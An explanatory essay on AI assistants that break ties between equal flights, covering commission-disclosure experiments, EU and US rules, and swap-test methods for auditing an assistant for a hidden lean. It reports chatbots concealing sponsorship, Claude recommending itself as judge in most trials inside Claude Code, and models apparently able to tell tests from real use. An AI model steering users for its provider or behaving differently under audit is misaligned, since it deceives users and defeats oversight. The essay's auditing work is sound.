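It isn't clear that language models behave like this. Salvi and colleagues, whose chatbots promoted randomly chosen e-books, found that the models used nearly the same sales techniques whether or not the books carried a "Sponsored" label. The main difference was that the models sometimes presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality when the label was there. Moral licensing seems a greater danger among the people who run the assistant. Once a company has published a notice about commissions, its staff may feel freer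 to widen the indifference band.

### Pressure to go along with a disclosed interest

A disclosure can also sound like a request. For *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain recruited members of the public in Pittsburgh and had one person advise another on which of two lotteries to enter. In a pilot test, 98 percent of people preferred the first lottery, but in the main conditions the advisor won something only if the other person entered the second. The advisor handed over a written recommendation and watched the other person decide.

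Without disclosure, 42 percent of people chose the worse lottery, compared with 76 percent when the advisor disclosed the interest. The gap was larger in a second experiment with larger prizes, at 30 percent without disclosure and 75 percent with it. People who read the disclosure trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to help the advisor and were more uncomfortable refusing.

The pressure eased when the disclosure came from someone other than the advisor. When the researchers revealed the advisor's interest in a note the advisor didn't know about, 53 percent chose the worse lottery, compared with 75 percent when the advisor disclosed it. Deciding in private also helped, as did a chance to change one's mind later. A smaller conflict of interest may not help. *Insinuation Anxiety*, by the same three researchers, reports that people worry about seeming to accuse the advisor of bias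 whether the conflict is big or small.

People probably find it less awkward to refuse software than to refuse a stranger who is watching. Even so, an assistant shouldn't tell users that booking a particular flight "helps keep this service free", because that openly asks for a favour. It also seems safer for the app to show the commission on a separate line beside the two flights than for a friendly assistant to mention it in conversation.

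### Borrowers who mistook a payment for a cost

In 2002 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed that mortgage brokers disclose what lenders paid them. Direct lenders would not have had to disclose anything, even if they earned just as much. Lacko and Pappalardo, two economists at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, tested the idea on about 500 recent mortgage customers in *The Effect of Mortgage Broker Compensation Disclosures on Consumers and Competition* (2004). They showed each customer two hypothetical loans, one from a broker and one from a direct lender, without saying which was which. In one round the broker's loan was cheaper, and in the other the loans cost the same. The customers were split into five groups, three of which also saw the payment to the broker.

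| What customers did | Without the disclosure | With the disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the broker's loan when it was cheaper | 85–94% | 60–70% |
| Chose the more expensive loan | 0–3% | 16–27% |
| Recognised that equal loans cost the same | 95–99% | 49–57% |
| Would take either of two equal loans | 78–83% | 25–30% |

The last two rows describe a true tie. With the disclosure, about 60 percent of customers picked one of the two equal loans, and 75 to 90 percent of those customers avoided the broker's loan. Many seem to have mistaken the disclosed payment for an extra cost. The short forms made the disclosure hard to miss, and Lacko and Pappalardo warn that it would affect fewer people in the real market.

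If travellers reacted the same way, the provider would earn less by disclosing its commission. Suppose an assistant breaks the tie at random and discloses its $6 commission. Sixty percent of travellers then choose for themselves, and four fifths of those avoid the airline that pays the commission. That airline gets 32 percent of the bookings instead of half, and the provider's average income per booking falls from $3 to $1.92. Travellers gain nothing if the flights are equal. If the other flight costs $183 instead of $180, those who switch pay $3 more to avoid a commission that cost them nothing.

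Something similar may happen with AI recommendations. *ChatGPT Can't Sell* cites a 2026 finding by Farmer and Harding that explicit signs of a profit motive can reduce what people will pay for a product an AI recommends, compared with one a person recommends.

### Advisors who would rather have nothing to disclose

That loss of income gives the provider a reason to drop the commission. In most of the earlier experiments, advisors couldn't avoid the conflict. Sah and Loewenstein therefore reran the dot experiment and let advisors choose between earning $5 if the estimate was accurate and $10 if it was at least 100 too high.

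Requiring advisors to disclose their choice reduced the share who took the conflicted arrangement from 63 percent, when nobody would find out, to 33 percent. The share of estimators who came within ten dots of the truth rose from 14 to 35 percent. In another experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisors, disclosure reduced the share who accepted the conflict from 39 to 16 percent. Letting advisors decide whether to disclose worked nearly as well, because the other person could see when they had refused to disclose. Every advisor who turned down the conflict chose to disclose that.

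A company may care less than a person does about looking honest, and many of these advisors gave ethical reasons for their choice. But a provider has a commercial reason to advertise that it earns nothing from its recommendations, if users notice when a competitor can't make the same claim.

*Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy) suggests that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when agents compete for clients. This is doubtful for practical ties, because an advisor loses its reputation only if clients discover the bad advice, and a traveller on either of two equally good flights would find nothing wrong with the choice.

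Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, also criticise the favourable laboratory results, arguing that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the advisor is lying. Loewenstein and colleagues similarly report that people gave conflicted advice less weight when they also had independent advice, but only if both arrived together, each came with a statement of whether its source had a conflict, and the conflicted advice was clearly biased. An assistant can show both flights side by side and mark the one that pays, but in a tie its recommendation will never look clearly biased.

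### Labels and warnings in chatbots

Recent experiments with chatbots suggest that the content of a notice matters more than its presence. In the e-book study, 61 percent of readers chose a sponsored book after an unlabelled sales pitch. With a warning at the start and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book, 55.5 percent did, which wasn't a statistically significant difference. Salvi and colleagues also measured how well readers could identify the promoted books, and the average score rose from 18 percent to only 35 percent with the warning and labels.

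After the experiment, Salvi and colleagues explained the persuasion to readers and let them reconsider whether to keep their book or take a dollar instead. The share who kept the book fell by about five percentage points, whether or not readers had seen the labels. So the labels had left out something readers thought relevant.

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, tested an even vaguer notice. Their 2,100 investors chose between two index funds, one of which was certain to leave them with less money. Without advice, 64 percent chose the better fund. When a chatbot promoted the worse one, only 34 percent did. Another group heard that the chatbot belonged to their bank and that the bank's bonus depended on their choice. They did not learn which fund earned the bonus or how large it was, so they had no way to correct for the bank's interest, and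 35 percent chose the better fund.

A much more specific notice did reduce persuasion. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 with no notice and by 13.1 with a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated. It rose by only 6.3 points in a third group, which saw the same label together with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its purpose.

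The experiment tested opinions on policy rather than purchases, and the chatbot's instructions sounded more sinister than a $6 commission does. It also can't separate the effect of knowing the chatbot's aim from the effect of learning that it was told to conceal that aim. But all the participants already knew that a campaign was behind the conversation, and learning exactly what the chatbot had been told to do still helped them. For an assistant that breaks ties, the equivalent information is its tie-break rule.

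### What the law requires

European consumer law has two rules on rankings, which come from a 2019 directive amending older rules on unfair commercial practices and have applied since May 2022. First, a company that lets consumers search among products from different traders must explain the main factors in the ranking and their relative importance, in a place that is easy to reach from the results. General search engines have a similar duty under another law. Second, anyone who shows search results must clearly disclose any payment made specifically for a higher position.

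The rule on payments suits ties unusually well because it belongs to a list of practices that are unfair in all circumstances, so an authority doesn't have to show that the payment cost consumers money or changed their decisions. According to the directive's preamble, a higher commission counts as payment if it specifically leads to a higher ranking, while an ordinary listing fee doesn't. A company that lets the $6 break ties would therefore probably have to disclose it. If the assistant favours the same airline because of a tendency from training, nobody has paid for the position, so this rule doesn't require disclosure.

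The directive defines ranking as the relative prominence of products, whatever technology communicates it, so a spoken list counts. A single spoken recommendation should count too, since it gives one flight all the prominence, although the directive's definition, unlike the Digital Markets Act's, doesn't mention single results. The rule is hard to apply to an agent that searches and pays without showing any results. The general ban on misleading omissions still covers such an agent, but an authority would then have to show that the missing information was likely to affect the consumer's decision.

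The EU's platform-to-business regulation has applied since July 2020 and protects sellers. Platforms must explain the main ranking factors in their terms for business users, including any way to pay for a higher ranking. The second airline could therefore learn from its contract that commission breaks ties, whereas the traveller would have to look for those terms. The regulation can cover a voice assistant that connects airlines with customers. A chatbot that picks flights from public data and has no contract with the airlines generally doesn't count as an intermediary under the regulation. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing the regulation, so it is a poor basis for a long-term disclosure policy.

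Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explain that since August 2026 the EU's AI Act has required providers to tell people they are dealing with an AI system, but doesn't require them to disclose what the system is trying to achieve.

In the United States, the FTC relies mainly on a general ban on deceptive practices. Wu and colleagues note that the agency treats a ranking as deceptive if it appears objective but secretly depends on payment. In 2020 the FTC settled with LendEDU, a loan comparison site it had accused of selling places in rankings that the site called objective. In letters to search companies in 2013, FTC staff asked for clear labels on paid results. They wrote that if somebody asks a voice service for an Italian restaurant, the service should disclose any payment aloud, slowly and loudly enough for an ordinary listener to follow. In a 2023 article, FTC staff applied the same principle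 to chatbots that steer people because of a commercial relationship.

The letters and the article are guidance and are not binding in themselves. To prove deception, the FTC must also show that the missing or false information was *material*, meaning likely to affect what consumers do. A provider could argue, as it could under OpenAI's honesty rules, that a commission isn't material in a tie. That argument is much weaker if the assistant has claimed to be neutral, because the FTC presumes that express claims are material. Publishing "We chose at random" when it isn't true is therefore riskier than saying nothing.

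None of this guidance was written for an agent that buys without asking. Its logic suggests that the user should learn about payments before the decision. For such an agent, that means when the user assigns the task, or at the latest before the agent buys anything. Financial advisors, who owe their clients a fiduciary duty, must meet stricter standards.

### Three wordings for the flight to Chicago

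If the assistant breaks ties at random, it could show this beside the two flights:

> The Airline A and Airline B flights both leave at eight, cost $180 and suit you equally well. A random draw picked A. A pays us a commission and B doesn't, but your price is the same.

If the provider lets commissions break ties, an honest version is shorter:

> Airline A and Airline B are equally good and both cost $180. We recommend A because it pays us.

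An agent that has already bought the ticket could send this receipt, if the ticket allows changes:

> We booked you on Airline A's 8:00 flight for $180. Airline B had an equal flight at the same price, so we chose between them at random. Airline A paid us $6. You can switch for free until noon tomorrow.

Nobody has tested these messages on users, but the experiments support several of their features. All three messages name both airlines and identify the one that pays, which the bank's notice in Greubel and colleagues' study did not do. They give the price of both flights, to prevent the mistake borrowers made with equal loans. They also contain no appeal for support.

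The exact commission appears only in the receipt, because showing it before the purchase could distract the traveller from the price, as happened with the mortgages. A traveller who can switch later, in private, should also feel less pressure to please the assistant.

The message about the commission rule is most like the notice that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found effective, because it states the assistant's instructions. It would probably lead many travellers to choose Airline B, but it wouldn't prevent higher fares for those who accept the recommendation.

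The messages about a random draw are honest only if the software made one. The software should also insert these messages instead of having the model write them, since models that promote a sponsor often conceal the sponsorship. For a spoken reply, the first message can be shortened to about ten seconds: "Airline A at eight, $180. Airline B is just as good, but a random draw picked A. A pays us and B doesn't."

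A company that wants to compare wordings should test them on people rather than on models. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked eight leading models to judge where an ad should appear in a chatbot's answer. Even the most consistent models reversed about a quarter of their verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the two versions, and the models' preferences differed systematically from those of human readers.

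### When a standing notice is enough

An agent that plans a trip may break four ties, and a 35-word message about each would add 140 words that most people would soon stop reading. A standing notice, such as a banner or a settings page, could replace these messages, but it is also easy to ignore because users see it either once or constantly.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested permanent banners with 2,610 people who discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that flattered them. Banners that warned of the flattery slightly reduced trust in the chatbot, but not its influence. A banner that only identified the chatbot as AI made no detectable difference even to trust.

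User satisfaction is a poor guide to where a disclosure should go. Ai and colleagues collected more than 18,000 human judgments of the same ads in different positions. People generally preferred positions where the ad was less visible, and when it was labelled as sponsored, they preferred it closer to the end of the answer. A company that followed such ratings would tend to put its disclosures where the fewest people see them.

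A standing notice is enough for facts that are the same in every choice, such as the default indifference band, the order of the tie-break rules, how the software makes a draw, and whether the provider accepts commissions. If the provider earns the same from both tied options, it has no stake in which one wins, and another notice would waste the user's time.

When the provider earns more from the recommended option than from the one passed over, the advisor needs to tell the user at the moment of choice. If the purchase can't be undone, it has to do so before the user pays. In the trip with four ties, perhaps only the recommended hotel pays a higher commission than its closest rival, so the advisor needs to add only one message.

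For many small purchases, such as weekly groceries, even a notice for each tie may be too much. The user could agree to the rules once and then receive a regular summary: "Since January we have broken 50 ties for you, and 26 went to sellers that pay us." This is more useful than 50 separate notices because a bias toward sellers that pay the advisor shows up only in the total.

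## How to test an assistant for a hidden lean

An assistant could still have a lean if 26 of 50 ties went to sellers that pay its provider. An assistant that favored those sellers 60 percent of the time would produce 26 or fewer in about one test out of six. A single tie tells you even less, because an assistant choosing at random between two airlines would recommend the one that pays the provider half the time.

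Assistants also change their answers, so a lean shows up only as a pattern over many choices. *Why AI Product Recommendations Keep Changing* (Vikati and Ong, 2025) describes how ChatGPT gave three different answers to the same question about no-fee travel credit cards. Someone who asked only once could have suspected it of favouring whichever answer they got.

### Building a swap test

A *swap test* swaps the names or positions of otherwise identical options and checks whether the assistant's choice changes. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) links this method to hiring studies in which researchers changed only the name on a résumé and found a preference for names associated with white people.

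To test a travel assistant, write two offers for a flight from Boston to Chicago with the same price, arrival time, bag allowance and punctuality. Let them differ in one trivial detail, such as leaving at 8:00 or 8:05. If the two offers were word for word the same, exchanging the airlines' names would be no different from reversing the list, and the model might notice that the choice was artificial. Then combine the names, times and positions in four ways:

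| Version | Listed first | Listed second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Airline A, 8:00 | Airline B, 8:05 |
| 2 | Airline B, 8:05 | Airline A, 8:00 |
| 3 | Airline B, 8:00 | Airline A, 8:05 |
| 4 | Airline A, 8:05 | Airline B, 8:00 |

An assistant that always picks the first offer recommends Airline A in versions 1 and 4, and one that always picks the 8:00 flight recommends it in versions 1 and 2. In both cases Airline A gets exactly half the recommendations, so a share well away from half suggests that the airline's name is influencing the choice.

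The live assistant may always receive Airline A's flights first, so the test is worth repeating with the flights in their real order.

The next step is to vary what the model is told about who gains. Lehr and colleagues found that models favour whichever identity their instructions assign them, so a test involving the maker's own products should sometimes name the true maker, sometimes a false one and sometimes none. For the flights, the tester can tell the model that Airline A pays the commission, that Airline B does, or nothing about a commission. If the model favours Airline A by the same margin in all three versions, the commission isn't the cause.

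In *Telling an LLM who made it changes which vendor it recommends*, Pinkowish also hid a warning in one of the four vendors' proposals that the vendor would keep customers' data indefinitely and might share it. A model that still picks that vendor is either not reading closely or has a preference that affects more than ties.

The sampling settings must stay fixed, because temperature changes the size of the lean. *The Dice Roll Method* (Žatuchin, 2026) gives the standard formula, in which each possible next word has a probability proportional to e^(z/T), where z is the model's score for that word and T is the temperature. Suppose a model chooses between the airlines in a single word and names Airline A 55 percent of the time at a temperature of 1. It would name Airline A 66 percent of the time at 0.3 and 88 percent at 0.1. An auditor should use the live assistant's settings or, if those are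 secret, the provider's defaults, as Catal and colleagues did.

The last step is to count the choices. Testers should decide beforehand how to treat replies that name both airlines or neither. If software does the counting, people should check a sample. Catal and colleagues had two people label 400 of the programs their models wrote, and used the disagreements to correct the software until it matched the agreed labels in 397 cases.

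### How many trials it takes

Suppose the assistant really gives Airline A a share p of ties. To distinguish p from one half, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting the lean, an auditor needs about

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

independent trials.

| Airline A's true share of ties | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| 51% | 19,600 |
| 55% | 780 |
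| 60% | 190 |
| 70% | 47 |

In 780 trials, a fair assistant would pick Airline A between about 363 and 417 times in 95 percent of tests. An assistant with a 55 percent lean would pick it 429 times on average, just outside that range. With 47 trials, the fair range is 17 to 30, which is much wider as a share of the trials, but an assistant with a 70 percent lean would pick Airline A about 33 times on average. Chance variation in the share shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so detecting a lean 20 points from even takes about a sixteenth as many trials as detecting one 5 points from even.

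The trials have to be independent, so an auditor can't just ask one question 780 times. The answers would show how the assistant handles that route and that wording, and perhaps little else. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, similarly distinguishes a model's performance on a fixed set of questions from its performance on the wider population of similar questions. Suppose an auditor asks 78 questions ten times each, and answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.5. The 780 answers then carry about as much information as 140 independent ones (780 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5)), too few to detect even a 60 percent lean reliably.

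It is therefore better to ask many different questions a few times each. In *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to write more than 2,000 questions from the viewpoints of different kinds of customer, such as people on a tight budget. An auditor could vary the routes, dates and travellers in the same way.

According to Žatuchin, published audits of brand recommendations have run each question between 5 and 40 times. Žatuchin's simulations suggest that comparing two versions of a question with five runs of each would miss even a large difference more than 80 percent of the time. Žatuchin's company sells a product based on this method, and the paper originally recommended fixed numbers of runs that turned out to be based on synthetic data. In the corrected paper, Žatuchin advises auditors to run a pilot instead. Žatuchin also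 warns that providers can change how a model runs without changing its version name, so auditors should mix runs of the different test versions over time and compare early answers with late ones.

### Real products that are nearly tied

Real flights are rarely identical, so an auditor who studies an assistant's actual recommendations has to work with near-ties. Suppose the auditor collects several thousand choices between a flight that pays the provider and one that doesn't. Let D be the value to the traveller of the flight that pays minus the value of the other, and p the probability that the assistant recommends the flight that pays. The auditor can then fit the curve

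log(p / (1 − p)) = a + bD.

If the flights are tied, D is zero and p depends only on a. For example, if a is 0.4 and b is 0.2 per dollar, the assistant recommends the flight that pays its provider 60 percent of the time when the flights are tied, and half the time when that flight is $2 worse. An auditor who fits the curve doesn't have to choose an indifference band, but the curve smooths over sudden changes. If the assistant favours its provider only when the flights are within $1 of each other, a plain chart of p against D will show this better.

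Counting recommendations within a band is simpler, but the result can depend heavily on how wide the band is. Suppose an assistant gives the flight that pays every tie within $1 and otherwise always picks the better flight. If D is spread evenly between −$10 and $10, the auditor will find the following:

| Auditor's band | Share going to the flight that pays | Trials needed to detect the lean |
|---|---|---|
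| $1 | 100% | 6 |
| $2 | 75% | 29 |
| $5 | 60% | 190 |
| $10 | 55% | 780 |

A test that counts too wide a range of ratings as tied can hide a lean, even when the assistant favors the same option in every real tie. The famous skincare brand that Chu and Hou tested lost its advantage to a rival rated less than 0.1 star higher, so an auditor who treated ratings within half a star as tied would have seen a much weaker pattern.

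A wide band can also make an unbiased assistant appear to lean. If the flight that pays is the better one in 200 of the 300 pairs within $10, an honest assistant will recommend it 67 percent of the time. Auditors should choose their band before they see the results, and also report the results for narrower and wider bands.

All of this assumes the auditor can estimate D. On a shopping site, an auditor can adjust for price, ratings and delivery, or check how well products do after the site recommends them, but either method can give a wrong estimate if it leaves out something that matters.

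Jürgensmeier and Skiera (2023), in *Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms*, avoided much of this problem by comparing how prominent the same product was in search results when Amazon was the featured seller and when another company was. After further adjustments, they found an advantage for Amazon in only one of eight samples, bestsellers in France, where it was 4.9 percent. An auditor of a travel assistant could similarly wait for an airline to start or stop paying commission, then check whether the assistant recommends that airline in a different share of near-ties.

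### When half is the wrong target

Travellers may reasonably prefer one airline even when two offers look identical, perhaps because it treats people better when flights are cancelled. An assistant that recommends that airline 70 percent of the time could be serving them well, but a swap test that uses an even split as its baseline would wrongly count this as a lean towards the provider.

The raw share of choices can't establish favouritism by itself, which is why Catal and colleagues used unaffiliated models as a baseline and Dubash and Friedler used benchmark scores. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku chose its own code over DeepSeek's 75 percent of the time, but Gemini also chose Claude's code 63 percent of the time, and DeepSeek chose it 64 percent of the time. So only about 11 of Claude's 25 points above an even split could be favouritism, and no significant preference remained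 after the researchers removed surface differences in style. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) likewise found that models prefer text written by models, with no detectable extra preference for their own.

Other models are an imperfect standard because they may have learned the same unjustified bias toward famous brands. A better test is to switch the commission from one airline to the other, which keeps the brands the same. If the assistant recommends Airline A in 75 percent of trials when Airline A pays the commission and 70 percent when Airline B pays it, reputation can't explain the difference. But the auditor would need about 1,250 trials in each condition to detect that difference reliably.

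The assistant should include a company's reputation in its estimate of value if that reputation matters to travellers. Two flights may not be tied, for example, if one airline handles cancellations better than the other. If the provider says it breaks the remaining ties by a random draw between two companies, each should win about half of them, however popular its brand.

### TourMart

In a swap test, the auditor counts which option the assistant picks. TourMart, the audit tool that Liu published in May 2026, measures the effect of the assistant's sales message instead. The auditor supplies the assistant, a small simulated market of flights and hotels, and two settings: the weight travellers give the message and a cap on its effect. The test then has five steps:

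1. The assistant, under instructions to maximise commission, recommends a package and writes a message about it.
2. A template describes the same package by its price, commission rate and extras.
3. A second model plays the traveller, reads both descriptions, and scores each for fit, trust, risk and urgency.
4. A fixed formula turns the scores into money, adds the package's value minus its price, and accepts the package if the total reaches a threshold.
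5. The tool subtracts the acceptance rate with the template from the rate with the sales message.

For a traveller with a $2,000 budget, raising perceived fit by one point on a scale from −1 to 1 is worth $60, and the whole message can't be worth more than $100.

With a Qwen model as the traveller, Liu's 7.7-point effect came from 143 pairs of descriptions, all for packages close to the threshold. The sales message turned 12 rejections into acceptances and one acceptance into a rejection. With a Llama model, it changed only five decisions, all towards acceptance. Five changes are too few to meet the usual standard of significance, because the p-value is 0.0625 (2 × ½⁵) even when they all go the same way.

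Liu then widened the range around the threshold to get 270 pairs for the Llama model. The message changed eight decisions, all towards acceptance, a statistically significant result (p = 0.008). But the estimated effect fell from 3.5 to 3.0 percentage points, probably because the wider range included travellers who were harder to sway. A wide indifference band dilutes the effect in the same way.

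The travellers were all simulated, and Liu didn't calibrate the formula against real bookings. The assistant also failed one of Liu's quality checks, with refusals or hedges making up 56 percent of its messages against a limit of 20 percent. The template states the commission rate, so some of the measured effect may come from that disclosure rather than from salesmanship.

Liu proposes that a company could report the result as "7.7 extra commission-steered recommendations per 100 paired traveler sessions". That figure covers only customers close to a decision, but a board could easily apply it to all of the company's customers. The test also takes the recommended package as given, so an assistant could settle every tie in its provider's favour and still get a perfect result by describing each package neutrally.

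### What outsiders can't see

Anyone can paste two invented offers into a chatbot, but this doesn't reveal which flights the assistant leaves out when it runs its own search. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) points out that most research in this area has used APIs and questions written by researchers, not the apps that consumers use. Results can differ widely between an API and an app because apps add hidden instructions. Free Systems asked Claude to appoint an AI model as a judge and recommended a competitor for the job. Claude appointed itself 92 percent of the time inside Anthropic's Claude Code software and 7 percent of the time through the API.

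Commission terms are usually secret, so an outsider may not know which airline to watch. Testing 20 airlines at the 5 percent level would produce at least one false alarm 64 percent of the time, even if the assistant were fair. An auditor who finds a suspicious airline this way should confirm the result with new trials. Even then, the auditor couldn't connect the lean to money without the contracts or the provider's logs.

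A model might also behave better when it recognises a test. *Can frontier AI be impartial about itself?* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) presents a review by ChatGPT that mentions research by Needham and colleagues. They used 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and found that some models could tell tests from real use, though this doesn't show that models hide a lean during tests. An auditor can check for this by running the same swap test in an obvious form and in a disguised one, with real schedules and ordinary requests. A provider could also recognise hundreds of similar questions from one account, so the disguised version should use many accounts.

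### What a provider could publish

The provider can measure its own lean much more precisely than an outsider can. If the assistant picked between two flights at random with equal odds in 200 million tied purchases a year, each flight's share would rarely be more than 0.01 percentage points from half. A share of 50.1 percent would therefore be clear in the provider's logs, but an outsider would need about two million trials to detect it. At $6 a booking, that lean would earn the provider $1.2 million a year.

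A provider could publish how often its assistant breaks ties in favor of options that pay the provider, next to the rate its tie-break rule should have produced. For example, if one of three tied flights pays the provider, a fair draw should choose that flight a third of the time.

These two numbers could match even if the provider had dropped rival flights before the tie or widened the band to create more ties. The provider should therefore also publish the band, the share of purchases it treated as ties, and how often its search left only options that pay it. It should count yearly marketing fees as payment, and report each model version separately, because a new model can favour different sellers.

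Outsiders would still have to trust the provider's figures. As a stronger measure, the provider could give an independent auditor a copy of the live system, including its hidden instructions, and let the auditor change which airline the system lists as paying commission. The auditor could then test the effect of commission directly without learning what any airline actually pays.
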